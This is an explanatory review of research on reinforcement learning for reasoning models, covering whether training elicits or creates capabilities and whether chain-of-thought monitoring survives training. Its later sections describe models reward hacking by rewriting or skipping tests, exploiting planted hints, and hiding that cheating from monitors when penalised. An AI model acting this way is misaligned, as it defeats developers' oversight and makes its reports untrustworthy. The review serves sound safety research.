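These comparisons describe what changes but not which changes make the model more accurate. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this by changing how the starting model writes and measuring how much of the improvement from training each change recovered. They trained their main model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with GRPO on mathematics problems and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each and a limit of 8,192 tokens. Training raised the share of correct attempts from 10.00% to 19.32%.

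They then built a hybrid of the two models. At every position, both models predict the next token from the text so far. If their top choices match, the hybrid samples the token from the starting model as usual. If they differ, it uses the trained model's top choice. The top choices differed at about 4% of positions, or roughly 250 times per response.

| How the response was written | Correct attempts | Share of the gain recovered |
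|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.00% | 0% |
| Starting model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| The same, taking its own top choice wherever the two models disagree | 14.74% | 51% |
| Hybrid, taking the trained model's choice wherever they disagree | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.32% | 100% |

The 90.5% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 120 problems, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 77.0% to 108.6%. The result held up on MATH-500, where the same procedure recovered 87% to 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, including a Llama pair.

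A small share of the tokens can have this much influence because the starting model continues from the tokens the trained model has generated. The starting model's responses averaged 3,248 tokens and the trained model's 6,504. The hybrid's averaged 6,217, although the starting model generated 96% of each one.

The first borrowed token was always "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. Forcing that one word recovered about a third of the gain, but extending it to "Alright, I" gave only 11.61%. The starting model's score varied by about two points between runs, so the exact size of the opening's effect is uncertain.

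### Why more "Wait" is not enough

The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 times for the starting model, so the word is an obvious candidate to explain the rest of the gain. In one AIME problem, the task is to count the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy an equation. The equation splits into two cases, with 51 and 67 solutions, which a hybrid response added to get 118. The starting model would have begun a new section at that point, but the trained model chose "Wait". The starting model then wrote most of the check that followed, found that one pair belonged to both cases, and corrected the answer to 117. On its own, the starting model had failed this problem in all 16 attempts.

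Yet inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered accuracy. Zhang and colleagues inserted it whenever the starting model began a new section right after a formula, and accuracy fell to 4.48%. Under another rule, which inserted it whenever it was among the five most likely tokens, accuracy fell to 6.25%. All 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong, even though the trained model uses the word about as often. A pause helps if there is something to check, but a fixed rule inserts one whether or not there is.

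Most of the borrowed choices were also much less conspicuous. The researchers examined 38 successful hybrid responses to problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. About three-quarters of the changes were ordinary differences in wording. "Alright", "Wait" and the prefix "Re-" together made up only 2.6%. Some of the rest clearly mattered to the solution, such as replacing a number that broke one of the problem's conditions, but they fit no simple pattern.

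The positions where training changed the predictions most were mostly ones where the starting model was already unsure. A classifier that saw only the starting model's probabilities could identify them, ranking such a position above an ordinary one about 97% of the time. Those probabilities therefore already indicated where a choice mattered, but the starting model lacked the right choice at those points.

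Zhang and colleagues also tested whether training only makes a model favor responses that were already likely. They sampled the starting model's responses in proportion to the fourth power of their original probability, so that a response twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely. This raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 71.1% to 73.5% but did not consistently improve it on AIME. It also made the model repeat itself, and the share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Sharpening the original probabilities therefore does not reproduce the effect of reward, at least within the length limit they used.

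### Why the recovered shares are not separate causes

The table's 56% for later choices is the hybrid's total minus the 35% for the opening. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the later choices without the opening, which might have recovered much more or much less than 56%. The two figures therefore don't establish how much of the improvement is due to each part.

The recovery rate for one change depends on which other changes are already in place. Suppose a model fails a problem because it never checks for overlap, and either a careful opening or a later "Wait" would prompt the check. Each change alone would recover the whole gain, so the two recovery rates would add up to 200%. If the check required both changes, each alone would recover nothing.

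### What many attempts reveal

So far the score has been accuracy on a single attempt. To find out what a model can do at all, researchers let it try many times. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In practice they draw a larger number of samples, n, and count the correct ones, c. For each problem the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. The fraction is the chance that k samples chosen at random are all wrong. With eight samples of which two are correct, pass@2 is 1 − 15/28, or about 0.46.

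Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. For example, a starting model might solve each of two test problems 5% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Training has then raised pass@1 from 5% to 45% but lowered pass@100 from 99% to 50%, because with 100 attempts at each problem, the starting model almost certainly solves both and the trained model solves only the first.

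GRPO could produce such a result. When the model rarely solves a problem, it learns nothing about that problem from groups with no correct response. Meanwhile, updates from other problems keep changing the same parameters and may remove the approach that occasionally worked.

### Do starting models catch up?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover in multiple models. On six mathematics benchmarks, they compared pretrained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that others had trained on verifiable rewards. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the pretrained models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter pretrained model was ahead by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

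Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the crossover, although allowing many attempts does reward guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 23% chance of hitting the right one in 256 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, the starting model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were five of six clear cases for the starting model and four of six for the trained one. These samples are small, but they also found the crossover in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

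Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the trained models' reasoning was under the starting models, and concluded that the starting models could already have written it. They take this as evidence that training makes a model better at finding solutions within its existing range, and that it often narrows that range. The range did expand when a model learned from a stronger model's solutions. They limit their conclusion to the training methods of the time, and suggest that longer training or more interaction with an environment might change it.

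### Accuracy without the loss of variety

Zhang and colleagues found the same crossover with their 4-billion-parameter model, but the hybrid behaved differently:

| Attempts per problem | Starting model | Trained model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.26% | 19.77% | 18.98% |
| 16 | 31.02% | 39.41% | 41.69% |
| 64 | 43.29% | 51.85% | 54.73% |
| 256 | 61.64% | 61.40% | 67.50% |

The trained model's advantage had disappeared by 256 attempts, while the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems. The most likely reason is that the trained model had become repetitive. Among 16 responses to the same problem, the starting model produced 15.6 different openings on average, compared with 3.2 for the trained model and 9.7 for the hybrid. The number of different final answers fell less, from 9.4 for the starting model to 8.0 for the trained model, with the hybrid at 8.8.

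Raising the trained model's sampling temperature to get more variety lowered its score at 256 attempts to 59.1%. A mixture of whole responses from the two models, with 92% from the trained model, matched the hybrid's score on one attempt but reached only 61.45% at 256. The hybrid's advantage came from combining the two models within each response.

The hybrid leads the trained model by 6.1 points, with a confidence interval from 0.8 to 11.0. It leads the starting model by almost as much, but that interval just includes zero. The hybrid also has to run both models for every token, so it uses more compute for the same number of attempts. The researchers graded only final answers, so more variety may also have produced more lucky guesses. An 8-billion-parameter pair gave similar results, with 72.5% for the hybrid and 66.8% for the trained model.

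This complicates the argument from pass@k, because a trained model's own score at 256 attempts reflects both the quality of its choices and its loss of variety. Its choices may be better than that score suggests, although the experiment doesn't show that it made any choices the starting model couldn't have made.

### When random rewards work

If training mostly brings out what a model can already do, the reward may not need to contain much information. In 2025, Shao, Li and colleagues tested an extreme case by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. As Gupta and Joshi recount, its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. But most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, and the same training did little for Llama and OLMo 2 models or made them worse.

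In theory, random rewards should teach a model nothing, because updates cancel out on average when the reward doesn't depend on the response. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged for the same reason. One explanation for the gain is that clipping breaks this balance. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 stops gaining once it reaches 0.012, but a token at 0.9 never reaches its limit of 1.08 because probabilities can't exceed 1. Random updates could therefore favor tokens that are already likely. This would reinforce Qwen's existing habit of reasoning in the style of computer code, which works well on mathematics problems.

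*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this and argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. According to Gupta and Joshi, this line of work also found gains in models outside the Qwen family and attributed them to the strength of the starting model.

A third explanation is that the model had seen the test problems during pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this with newly generated calculation problems that could not have been in the model's pretraining data. Correct rewards led to steady improvement, random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards made performance collapse. With correct rewards, the Qwen model passed the best result it had achieved in 16 attempts before training, while a Llama model did not. *Exploration vs Exploitation* replies that the problems used for its own training do not appear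 among the listed sources of Qwen's pretraining data. But it acknowledges possible contamination from MATH, and an old benchmark could be contaminated even if the training problems were not.

The effect of random rewards also depends on the prompt. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained models on strings of random tokens, either alone or with an instruction to solve a math problem. The results differed sharply, although neither version contained a real problem and the rewards were random in both. The proposed explanation is that the instruction leads the model to write something like mathematics, and some random updates then happen to strengthen that behavior.

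Researchers haven't settled which explanation is right, and more than one may be. A higher score on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a model has learned from its reward. The results on new problems suggest that correct rewards matter when a model can't rely on memory.

### Does longer training change the answer?

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the models they tested hadn't been trained for long enough. NVIDIA's *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that prolonged reinforcement learning can uncover strategies that the starting model does not find even with extensive sampling.

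Training for longer can require resetting parts of the system. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a run whose programming score suddenly dropped when it was simply extended. In other runs, improvement stalled while the KL divergence from the reference model rose sharply. The remedy was to make the current policy the new reference model and restart the optimizer, which keeps track of recent updates.

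The formula for the optimal policy shows why moving the reference could matter. With β = 0.5, a reward of 1 multiplies the odds of a response by about 7.4. A response with initial odds of one in a million therefore stays rare as long as the reference is fixed. But if each round of training reached the optimum and then became the new reference, seven rounds would make the response more likely than not. R1-Zero's developers also replaced its reference model every 400 steps.

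NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the gains from prolonged training shrank after thousands of steps, and performance then stagnated or began to decline. The argument from the formula also has a gap, because a model can learn from a rare response only if it samples one.

### Watching new strategies form

It is hard to prove that an ordinary language model's strategy is new, because nobody can search all of the model's pretraining data. Two groups of researchers therefore controlled what their models learned before reinforcement learning, and came to different conclusions.

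In *Select and Improve* (2026), models solved arithmetic problems in a number system that wraps around after 11 or 13 values. Supervised fine-tuning on problems of two to five steps taught some models to reason forward, some backward, and some both ways. Reinforcement learning then used problems of six to nine steps. Models taught only one strategy did not develop the other during this stage. They got better at the type of problem their strategy suited, made essentially no progress on the other type, and leveled off at about 50% to 60% overall. The model taught both strategies improved further because it could learn which one to use.

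Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, did see new strategies. They trained a small model from scratch on a system of rules for rewriting strings of letters. If one rule lets "ae" become "c" and another lets "bc" become "a", the model can shorten "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". Its pretraining examples each showed a single application of a rule. During reinforcement learning, it had to reduce a long string to one letter within 256 tokens, and it was rewarded only for the final letter. On harder problems, applying one rule at a time took more than 256 tokens.

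On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 test problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts, though it had trained on only the three easier levels. It had learned to combine rules, for example by going from "bae" to "a" in one step. For about the first 5,000 rounds of training, it mainly improved at using single rules. Combined steps then became more common, and by about round 12,500 they outnumbered single-rule steps. The model also reused many of these combinations on later problems.

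Abdulsalam and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning a model on its own successful responses, which improved faster at first but then leveled off. That model tried plenty of shortcuts too, but many of them broke the rules. The reward checked only the output format and the last letter, so a response could contain an invalid step and still succeed. Fine-tuning copied such steps along with the valid ones, while GRPO also learned from failures. If n of the G responses in a group succeed, the pressure on a particular kind of step has the same sign as

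k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

where k⁺ and k⁻ are the numbers of successful and failed responses that contain it. Suppose four of eight responses succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in two of the successes and three of the failures. The result is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. Fine-tuning on successes would have copied it twice.

The new strategies also depended on the pretraining data. They emerged when the data often contained several shortening steps in a row, but largely failed to appear when it had just as many shortening steps with fewer in succession. This may explain why the two studies disagree. The model had practiced the pieces of the combined steps in sequence, whereas backward reasoning isn't made up of forward steps.

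A second experiment used Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to remove one gate at a time, and it solved 39 of 40 problems that this method could finish within the 128-token limit. It rarely solved longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, out of 40 problems at each of four increasing levels of difficulty, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4, with 16 attempts per problem. Every success used a valid combined step. On seven of nine circuits, the model also applied a simplification that it had never seen or needed in training. It never found another simplification, which had a different structure, in 11 opportunities.

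These problems were hard mainly because the response length was limited. With more tokens, the starting model might have solved many of them one gate at a time. Training clearly taught it new, shorter procedures, but it's less clear whether the trained model can solve any problem that the starting model couldn't have solved with a longer response.

### Eliciting a capability or creating one

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, offer a precise way to state the disagreement. They define a model's accessible support as what it can produce within a practical budget of samples, search and training. The budget matters because almost every sequence of tokens has some probability above zero, so a starting model could eventually produce almost any solution. Training elicits a capability if it makes behavior within the accessible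 support more reliable, and creates one if it extends that support.

They distinguish four situations. Some behavior is already common, and training only stabilizes it. Some is rare but appears if the model tries often enough, and reward can then improve results dramatically without creating any new behavior. Some requires a series of unlikely intermediate steps, so ordinary sampling almost never produces it. And some is outside the model's range altogether, so training has nothing to reinforce until the model gets new information.

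The second and third situations differ mainly in sampling. The formula for the optimal policy implies that a correct response with odds of one in a million can overtake a wrong one if β is below about 0.07. R1-Zero used 0.001, so the penalty would not have prevented this. But with 16 samples per question, such a response would appear about once in 62,500 groups. R1-Zero was trained on each question fewer than two times on average, so it could not have learned the solution from that question alone.

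Li and Liu conclude that crossing such a barrier requires changing how the system generates its attempts, for example through search, tools, rewards for intermediate steps or interaction with an environment. Experiments by Abdulsalam and colleagues suggest that training on a mixture of easy and hard problems can sometimes be enough. The model learned combined steps from its successes on the easier problems, and these steps changed the attempts it sampled on the harder ones.

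Yue and colleagues are therefore right when the starting model can already produce complete solutions within a realistic number of attempts, and training uses only the model's own attempts at a fixed set of problems. The case for new capabilities is strongest when the model already has the necessary skills, is rewarded for combining them on easier problems, and trains long enough to reuse those combinations. If the model lacks a whole strategy, as in *Select and Improve*, rewarding the answer is unlikely to teach it that strategy.

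The classification also depends on the budget, and Li and Liu don't propose a standard one. At 256 attempts, the model that Zhang and colleagues trained solved no more AIME problems than its starting model, which points to elicitation. At 1,024 attempts, the circuit model's combined steps count as a new capability, but many more attempts or a longer response limit could change that.

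## Does the written reasoning still show what the model is doing?

A chain of thought can reveal that a model is cheating on its tests, or agreeing with a user only to please them, even when the answer doesn't. Whether it still does after training depends mostly on what affects the reward. In runs that rewarded only the result, the reasoning has usually stayed about as revealing as before, and early in training it has often become more so. But if the reward penalizes a model for writing about cheating, the model can learn to cheat without writing about it.

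### Correct, readable and informative

Suppose a model finds the answer key to the pencil problem in a stray file, copies the 18, and then writes out the three lines of arithmetic. Its reasoning is correct and readable but not informative, because nothing in it shows that the model used the key. If the model had written "the key says 18, so I'll make the numbers fit" and then got the multiplication wrong, the reasoning would be incorrect but much more informative. The same admission in French would be just as informative, but not readable to someone who knows only English.

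To be monitorable, written reasoning must be informative and readable, but it doesn't have to be correct. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) calls reasoning faithful with respect to some property of the model's behavior if it contains all the information relevant to predicting that property. A monitor, usually another language model, must also be able to extract that information. If one monitor can predict the property from the text and another can't, the second is failing to extract information that the text contains. If every monitor fails, nobody can be sure whether the information is missing or unreadable.

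This standard doesn't require a full account of the model's internal computation, which no readable text could give. Baker and colleagues argue that a bad thought matters only if it eventually affects what the model does, and that actions are much easier to label than thoughts.

### Scoring a monitor

In December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, proposed a score that OpenAI now uses for its models:

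g-mean² = (share of real cases that the monitor flags) × (share of other cases that it leaves alone)

If a monitor flags 80 of 100 responses that cheated and clears 90 of 100 that didn't, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Flagging everything scores 0, and flagging at random half the time scores 0.25. Plain accuracy would be misleading because a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate when a model cheats on 1% of tasks.

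The harder problem is to establish what the model really did without relying on its reasoning. Guan and colleagues use three kinds of test:

- **Intervention tests** change the prompt, for example by adding that a Stanford professor favors answer D. The monitor has to detect that the hint influenced the answer.
- **Process tests** use problems that experts believe have only a few possible solutions. If the model gets the right answer, it almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor has to find it in the reasoning.
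- **Outcome-property tests** use results that give the behavior away. If a coding task is impossible and the model's program still passes the tests, the model must have cheated.

A model given a hint toward D might have chosen D anyway, so a monitor's score for catching real cases has to be adjusted. Suppose the model picks D 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint then accounts for at least 0.60/0.85, or about 71%, of the D answers given with the hint. A monitor that flags 71% of those answers scores 1 for catching real cases, and one that flags half scores 0.50/0.706, or about 0.71. This scoring is lenient because 71% is only a minimum. If the model follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses among four options, the hint accounts for 0.80/0.85, or about 94%, of the D answers.

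Most of the reasoning models that Guan and colleagues tested were fairly monitorable, and a monitor that read only the reasoning did much better than one that read only the actions and answers. But OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports very low monitorability scores on a test of whether models side with the user in personal disputes. Monitors also missed cases in which a model falsely claimed to have finished an impossible task. A model can make such a claim without reasoning in writing, and written reasoning is a less reliable guide to behavior that doesn't depend on it. OpenAI has released data and code for many of these tests and has added results to the safety reports of models going back to o3.

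### When only the result earns reward

The formula for the optimal policy suggests that two responses with equal rewards will keep the relative odds they had before training. A model that cheats openly earns the same outcome reward as one that cheats silently, so the reward gives it no incentive to hide its plan. Writing the plan down may even help. Baker and colleagues point out that a model that has just written that it will try to skip some tests is more likely to skip them. If open planning makes success more likely, training reinforces it. However, an outcome reward doesn't favor informative reasoning for its own sake, and a length limit gives the model an incentive to leave things out.

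Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, followed what happens in practice. They trained two reasoning models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, using GRPO with rewards for accuracy and format only. They then measured g-mean², mostly with hints. The table shows the average change over tests in science, code and general knowledge:

| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
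|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four types | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early, and it was largest when the data included instruction following, in which the response has to satisfy explicit constraints such as a word limit. A final stage of instruction-following training also raised the models' peak scores, from 0.54 to 0.64 for the larger one and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the smaller one. These gains are somewhat overstated, because the early column compares the starting model with the best checkpoint of the first 300 steps, and the best of several noisy measurements tends to be higher than the starting score even if the model hasn't improved. Training on science made the larger model less monitorable on code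 and on tests of deliberate underperformance.

The smaller model's score also depended on the difficulty of the problems. After 400 steps of training on mathematics, it averaged 0.39 if it had trained on problems it could already solve at least half the time, and 0.21 if it had trained on harder ones. Its score also fell as the maximum response length in training rose, from 0.36 with 4,096 tokens to 0.29 with 8,192, although the longer limit slightly improved task performance. All of these scores are low. If the monitor wrongly flags 5% of innocent responses, a score of 0.36 means it catches only about 38% of real cases.

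Xiong and colleagues link the gains in monitorability to the loss of variety described in the previous section. Checkpoints with more predictable responses were usually easier to monitor. On hard problems the model rarely succeeds, so the reward has less chance to narrow its responses. Task performance correlated positively with monitorability in some domains and negatively in others, so better reasoning ability did not explain the gains.

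However, the more monitorable checkpoints paid more attention to the prompt and often less attention to their reasoning when answering. The hints are in the prompt, so a model that refers to its prompt more often could score better even if its reasoning has little influence on its answer. To check this, Xiong and colleagues altered the end of the reasoning and observed whether the answer changed to match. The results agreed well with g-mean² on most tasks for the larger model but less consistently for the smaller one, so some of the smaller model's improvement may be superficial.

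Guan and colleagues tracked two much larger training runs, those of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Average monitorability rose considerably at the start and then stayed mostly level, apart from a noticeable drop in the middle of the Codex run. Monitorability generally rose and fell with the length of the reasoning. On three artificial tests, o3 became less monitorable. Guan and colleagues attribute two of these declines to shorter reasoning on those tests, and the third at least partly to a weakness in the metric. They conclude that reinforcement learning at this scale does not materially reduce monitorability, but they stress that they studied only two runs.

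The two studies varied reasoning length in different ways, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. Guan and colleagues varied how long a finished model reasoned. They found that models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, which gives a monitor more to read. Xiong and colleagues varied the limit on reasoning length during training, and their small model became harder to monitor when that limit was higher. They suspect that a higher limit encourages rambling or repetitive reasoning.

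### Less control over the reasoning

During training, models may also get worse at following instructions about their reasoning, which looks reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes tests in which a model must solve a problem while following such an instruction, for example to write its reasoning only in lowercase. The 13 models tested complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. OpenAI also tested an open model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, throughout reinforcement learning, and its compliance rate fell by more than a factor of ten.

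A model that can't change the style of its reasoning on request may also be unable to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. OpenAI treats the result as an early-warning measure and acknowledges that it doesn't know why models have so little control over their reasoning. However, Cheng (2026) reports in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had much stronger control than other models, and that nobody had noticed because the test didn't exist when the model came out.

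The test also provides little evidence about what a reward can do. A model may lack the skill to follow an instruction about its reasoning, but a reward doesn't depend on that skill, because the training algorithm changes the probabilities of the tokens directly. After thousands of updates, a model can stop writing a word that it couldn't avoid when asked.

### How a penalty on the answer reaches the reasoning

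Developers often penalize unwanted content in a model's answers. This can also make that content less common in the reasoning, although many assume that hiding the reasoning from the grader prevents this. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (July 2025), lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model a puzzle whose answer it could reliably get only by reading the program that checked it. One version of the reward penalized the output for containing the word "verifier", the prompt's name for that program. In another, a model judged whether the output talked about reading the program's code. The trained model still submitted the right answer nearly every time, but its reasoning mentioned reading the program less often, even though no grader had seen the reasoning.

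Later that year, the group reported the same effect on multiple-choice questions. The researchers chose the "correct" answers at random and revealed them in a hint, so a model could score well only by using the hint. Penalizing any mention of the hint in the output also made the model mention it much less in its reasoning, but the model kept using the hint to answer.

The policy gradient shows how this happens. Let z be the reasoning and y the answer, and let the reward be a task reward T minus a penalty P that depends only on the answer. The gradient is then

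E[(T − P) · (∇log π(z | x) + ∇log π(y | x, z))]

Multiplying this out gives several terms, including −P · ∇log π(z | x), through which the penalty on the answer changes the probability of the reasoning. Suppose half of the model's chains of thought mention the hint. The answer mentions it 80% of the time after these and 20% of the time after the others. If each mention in the answer carries a one-point penalty, the average penalty is 0.5. The average is 0.8 after reasoning that mentions the hint and 0.2 after reasoning that doesn't, so the penalty gives the first kind an advantage of −0.3 and the second +0.3. Training therefore makes reasoning that doesn't mention the hint more likely, because it tends to lead to answers that don't mention it either.

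Feedback on a model's answers can also change its reasoning, because the same parameters produce both. An update that teaches the model to avoid a subject in its answers can make it avoid the subject everywhere, including in its reasoning.

Each route has its own remedy. Developers can drop the term responsible, so that the penalty affects only the answer's tokens, or they can use separate models for the reasoning and the answer. On the puzzle, using both remedies eliminated the spillover and kept the reward high. On the questions with hints, using both kept mentions of the hint in the reasoning, but the model earned almost no reward. Each remedy by itself also preserved those mentions but lowered the reward somewhat.

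How much this matters for large models is uncertain. Safety researcher Rohin Shah commented on the July note that the model needed little or no reasoning to cheat, and that training on a single task lets a model learn tricks specific to that task. The later experiments added more tasks, but the model still didn't need the text that disappeared. The group agrees that its results don't contradict earlier evidence that reasoning still shows what a model is doing when the model can't do the task without it. In a third experiment, on factoring polynomials, the penalized formula disappeared from the reasoning because the model had stopped writing it at all, so the change in the reasoning didn't conceal anything.

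### A penalty for stated intent to cheat

Baker and colleagues tested direct pressure on the reasoning, but first they measured how much reading it helps to catch cheating. While OpenAI trained what was then its most advanced reasoning model, GPT-4o checked the transcripts for cheating on programming tasks. The model in training had found two tricks that worked in almost every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other caused the tests to be skipped. GPT-4o caught 95% of these cases when it could read the reasoning, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions and outputs.

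If a monitor can spot cheating so well, an obvious next step is to make its verdict part of the reward. Baker and colleagues tried this with a less advanced model. The model received a small codebase with some failing tests and earned a reward if all the tests passed. The prompt prohibited editing the tests, but the environment didn't prevent it. To measure cheating without relying on the reasoning, the researchers restored the original tests and counted a solution as cheating if it had passed before but now failed.

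In the baseline run, only the tests determined the reward. The model cheated more and more, and wrote openly about it in its reasoning. By the middle of training, the GPT-4o monitor caught nearly every case from the reasoning alone. In the other run, the reward also depended on not triggering the monitor. This model cheated less than the baseline and produced more genuine solutions, but it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In a typical example, the model considered some sensible repairs, planned to double-check a few functions, and then rewrote a test to always pass.

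The formula for the optimal policy predicts this pattern. The table uses made-up starting probabilities and β = 0.25, which multiplies the relative odds of a response with a reward of 1 by about 54.6:

| Response | Before training | Tests only | Tests and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine solution | 20% | 37% | 82% |
| Cheats and says so | 30% | 56% | 2% |
| Cheats silently | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Fails the tests | 47% | 2% | 4% |

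The monitor reduces cheating from about 61% to 15%, because most of the cheating was open and now gets no reward. But silent cheating gets the same reward as a genuine solution, so it doubles and makes up about 85% of the cheating that remains. A developer who relied on the monitor would see only the open cheating and conclude that the model cheats 2% of the time.

The effect of the extra reward also depends on how long training runs. Early in the real experiment, the model trained with it solved more problems honestly than the baseline and cheated no more. The researchers also simulated using the monitor as a filter, sampling up to 32 solutions and keeping the first one it accepted. About a quarter of the way through training, the rate at which cheating solutions got past the filter began to climb quickly for the model trained against the monitor, but stayed low for the baseline. Developers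 could in principle stop before that point, but finding it requires an independent measure of cheating. Baker and colleagues had one only because they had built the tasks to provide it.

The experiment probably overstates the danger in one respect, because the monitor saw only the reasoning. Anyone who looked at the actions could have noticed the edited tests. More complicated cheating may also be hard to do without planning it in writing. Baker and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as models become able to do more without written reasoning.

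They also describe a weaker form of pressure. If developers use a monitor only to find and repair faulty training tasks, they fix the faults it notices, while cheating it misses continues to earn reward. Baker and colleagues had found no evidence of harm from this.

### Google's run with visible reasoning

In October 2026, Google described a similar effect in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The evidence came from a small training run that was not part of any released model. According to Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, the run had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Cheng quotes the main figures:

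- Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent.
- Features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. The model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its hacks, so the effect was less complete than in the experiment by Baker and colleagues.

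In a comparable Google run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model's statements about hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This is good evidence that the penalty, not ordinary training, caused the drop in the first run. It is weaker evidence about the hacking itself, which can increase without any penalty, as it did in Baker and colleagues' baseline run. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

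### Accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies have also exposed the reasoning of released models to graders by mistake. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, collects the incidents at Anthropic. In the largest, a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of its training. Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of the older Claude Opus 4 to graders, apparently because it had not made clear whether its teams should avoid this.

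Redwood Research argues that the 8% error should have been easy to find, because reading exactly what the reward function received in 100 random samples would probably have revealed it. An automated test could change only the reasoning in a sample and check whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that building a process to catch most such errors before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

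The post also praises OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI then built a system to detect such errors, searched its earlier training runs, and found that some of its graders had also received the reasoning. This affected several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which these graders had scored 1.5% of the episodes.

OpenAI investigated whether this had done any damage. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes the evidence:

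- Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly.
- The models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant, with no effect on its score, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately let graders see the reasoning and measured whether particular features of it changed. Various amounts of such training were not enough to change them, and all but one of the experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models.

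Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI that serious harm is unlikely. Its reviewer writes that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying these models that the news would otherwise have caused. There may still be an effect too narrow for these measurements to detect. If two graders disagree 3% of the time just because their prompts differ, comparing them can't show whether access to the reasoning changes 1% of the scores.

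The review describes a hypothetical case in which the model wrote that it wanted power in 0.1% of the graded episodes, and the grader marked it down only in those. Since 1.5% of episodes were graded, that would be 15 episodes in every million. The model might learn never to mention such a goal, while its reasoning about hints, theorems and impossible coding tasks stayed the same, and so did its monitorability score. The reviewer puts the chance that training suppressed something of this kind at about 3%. OpenAI staff said they thought the scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons.

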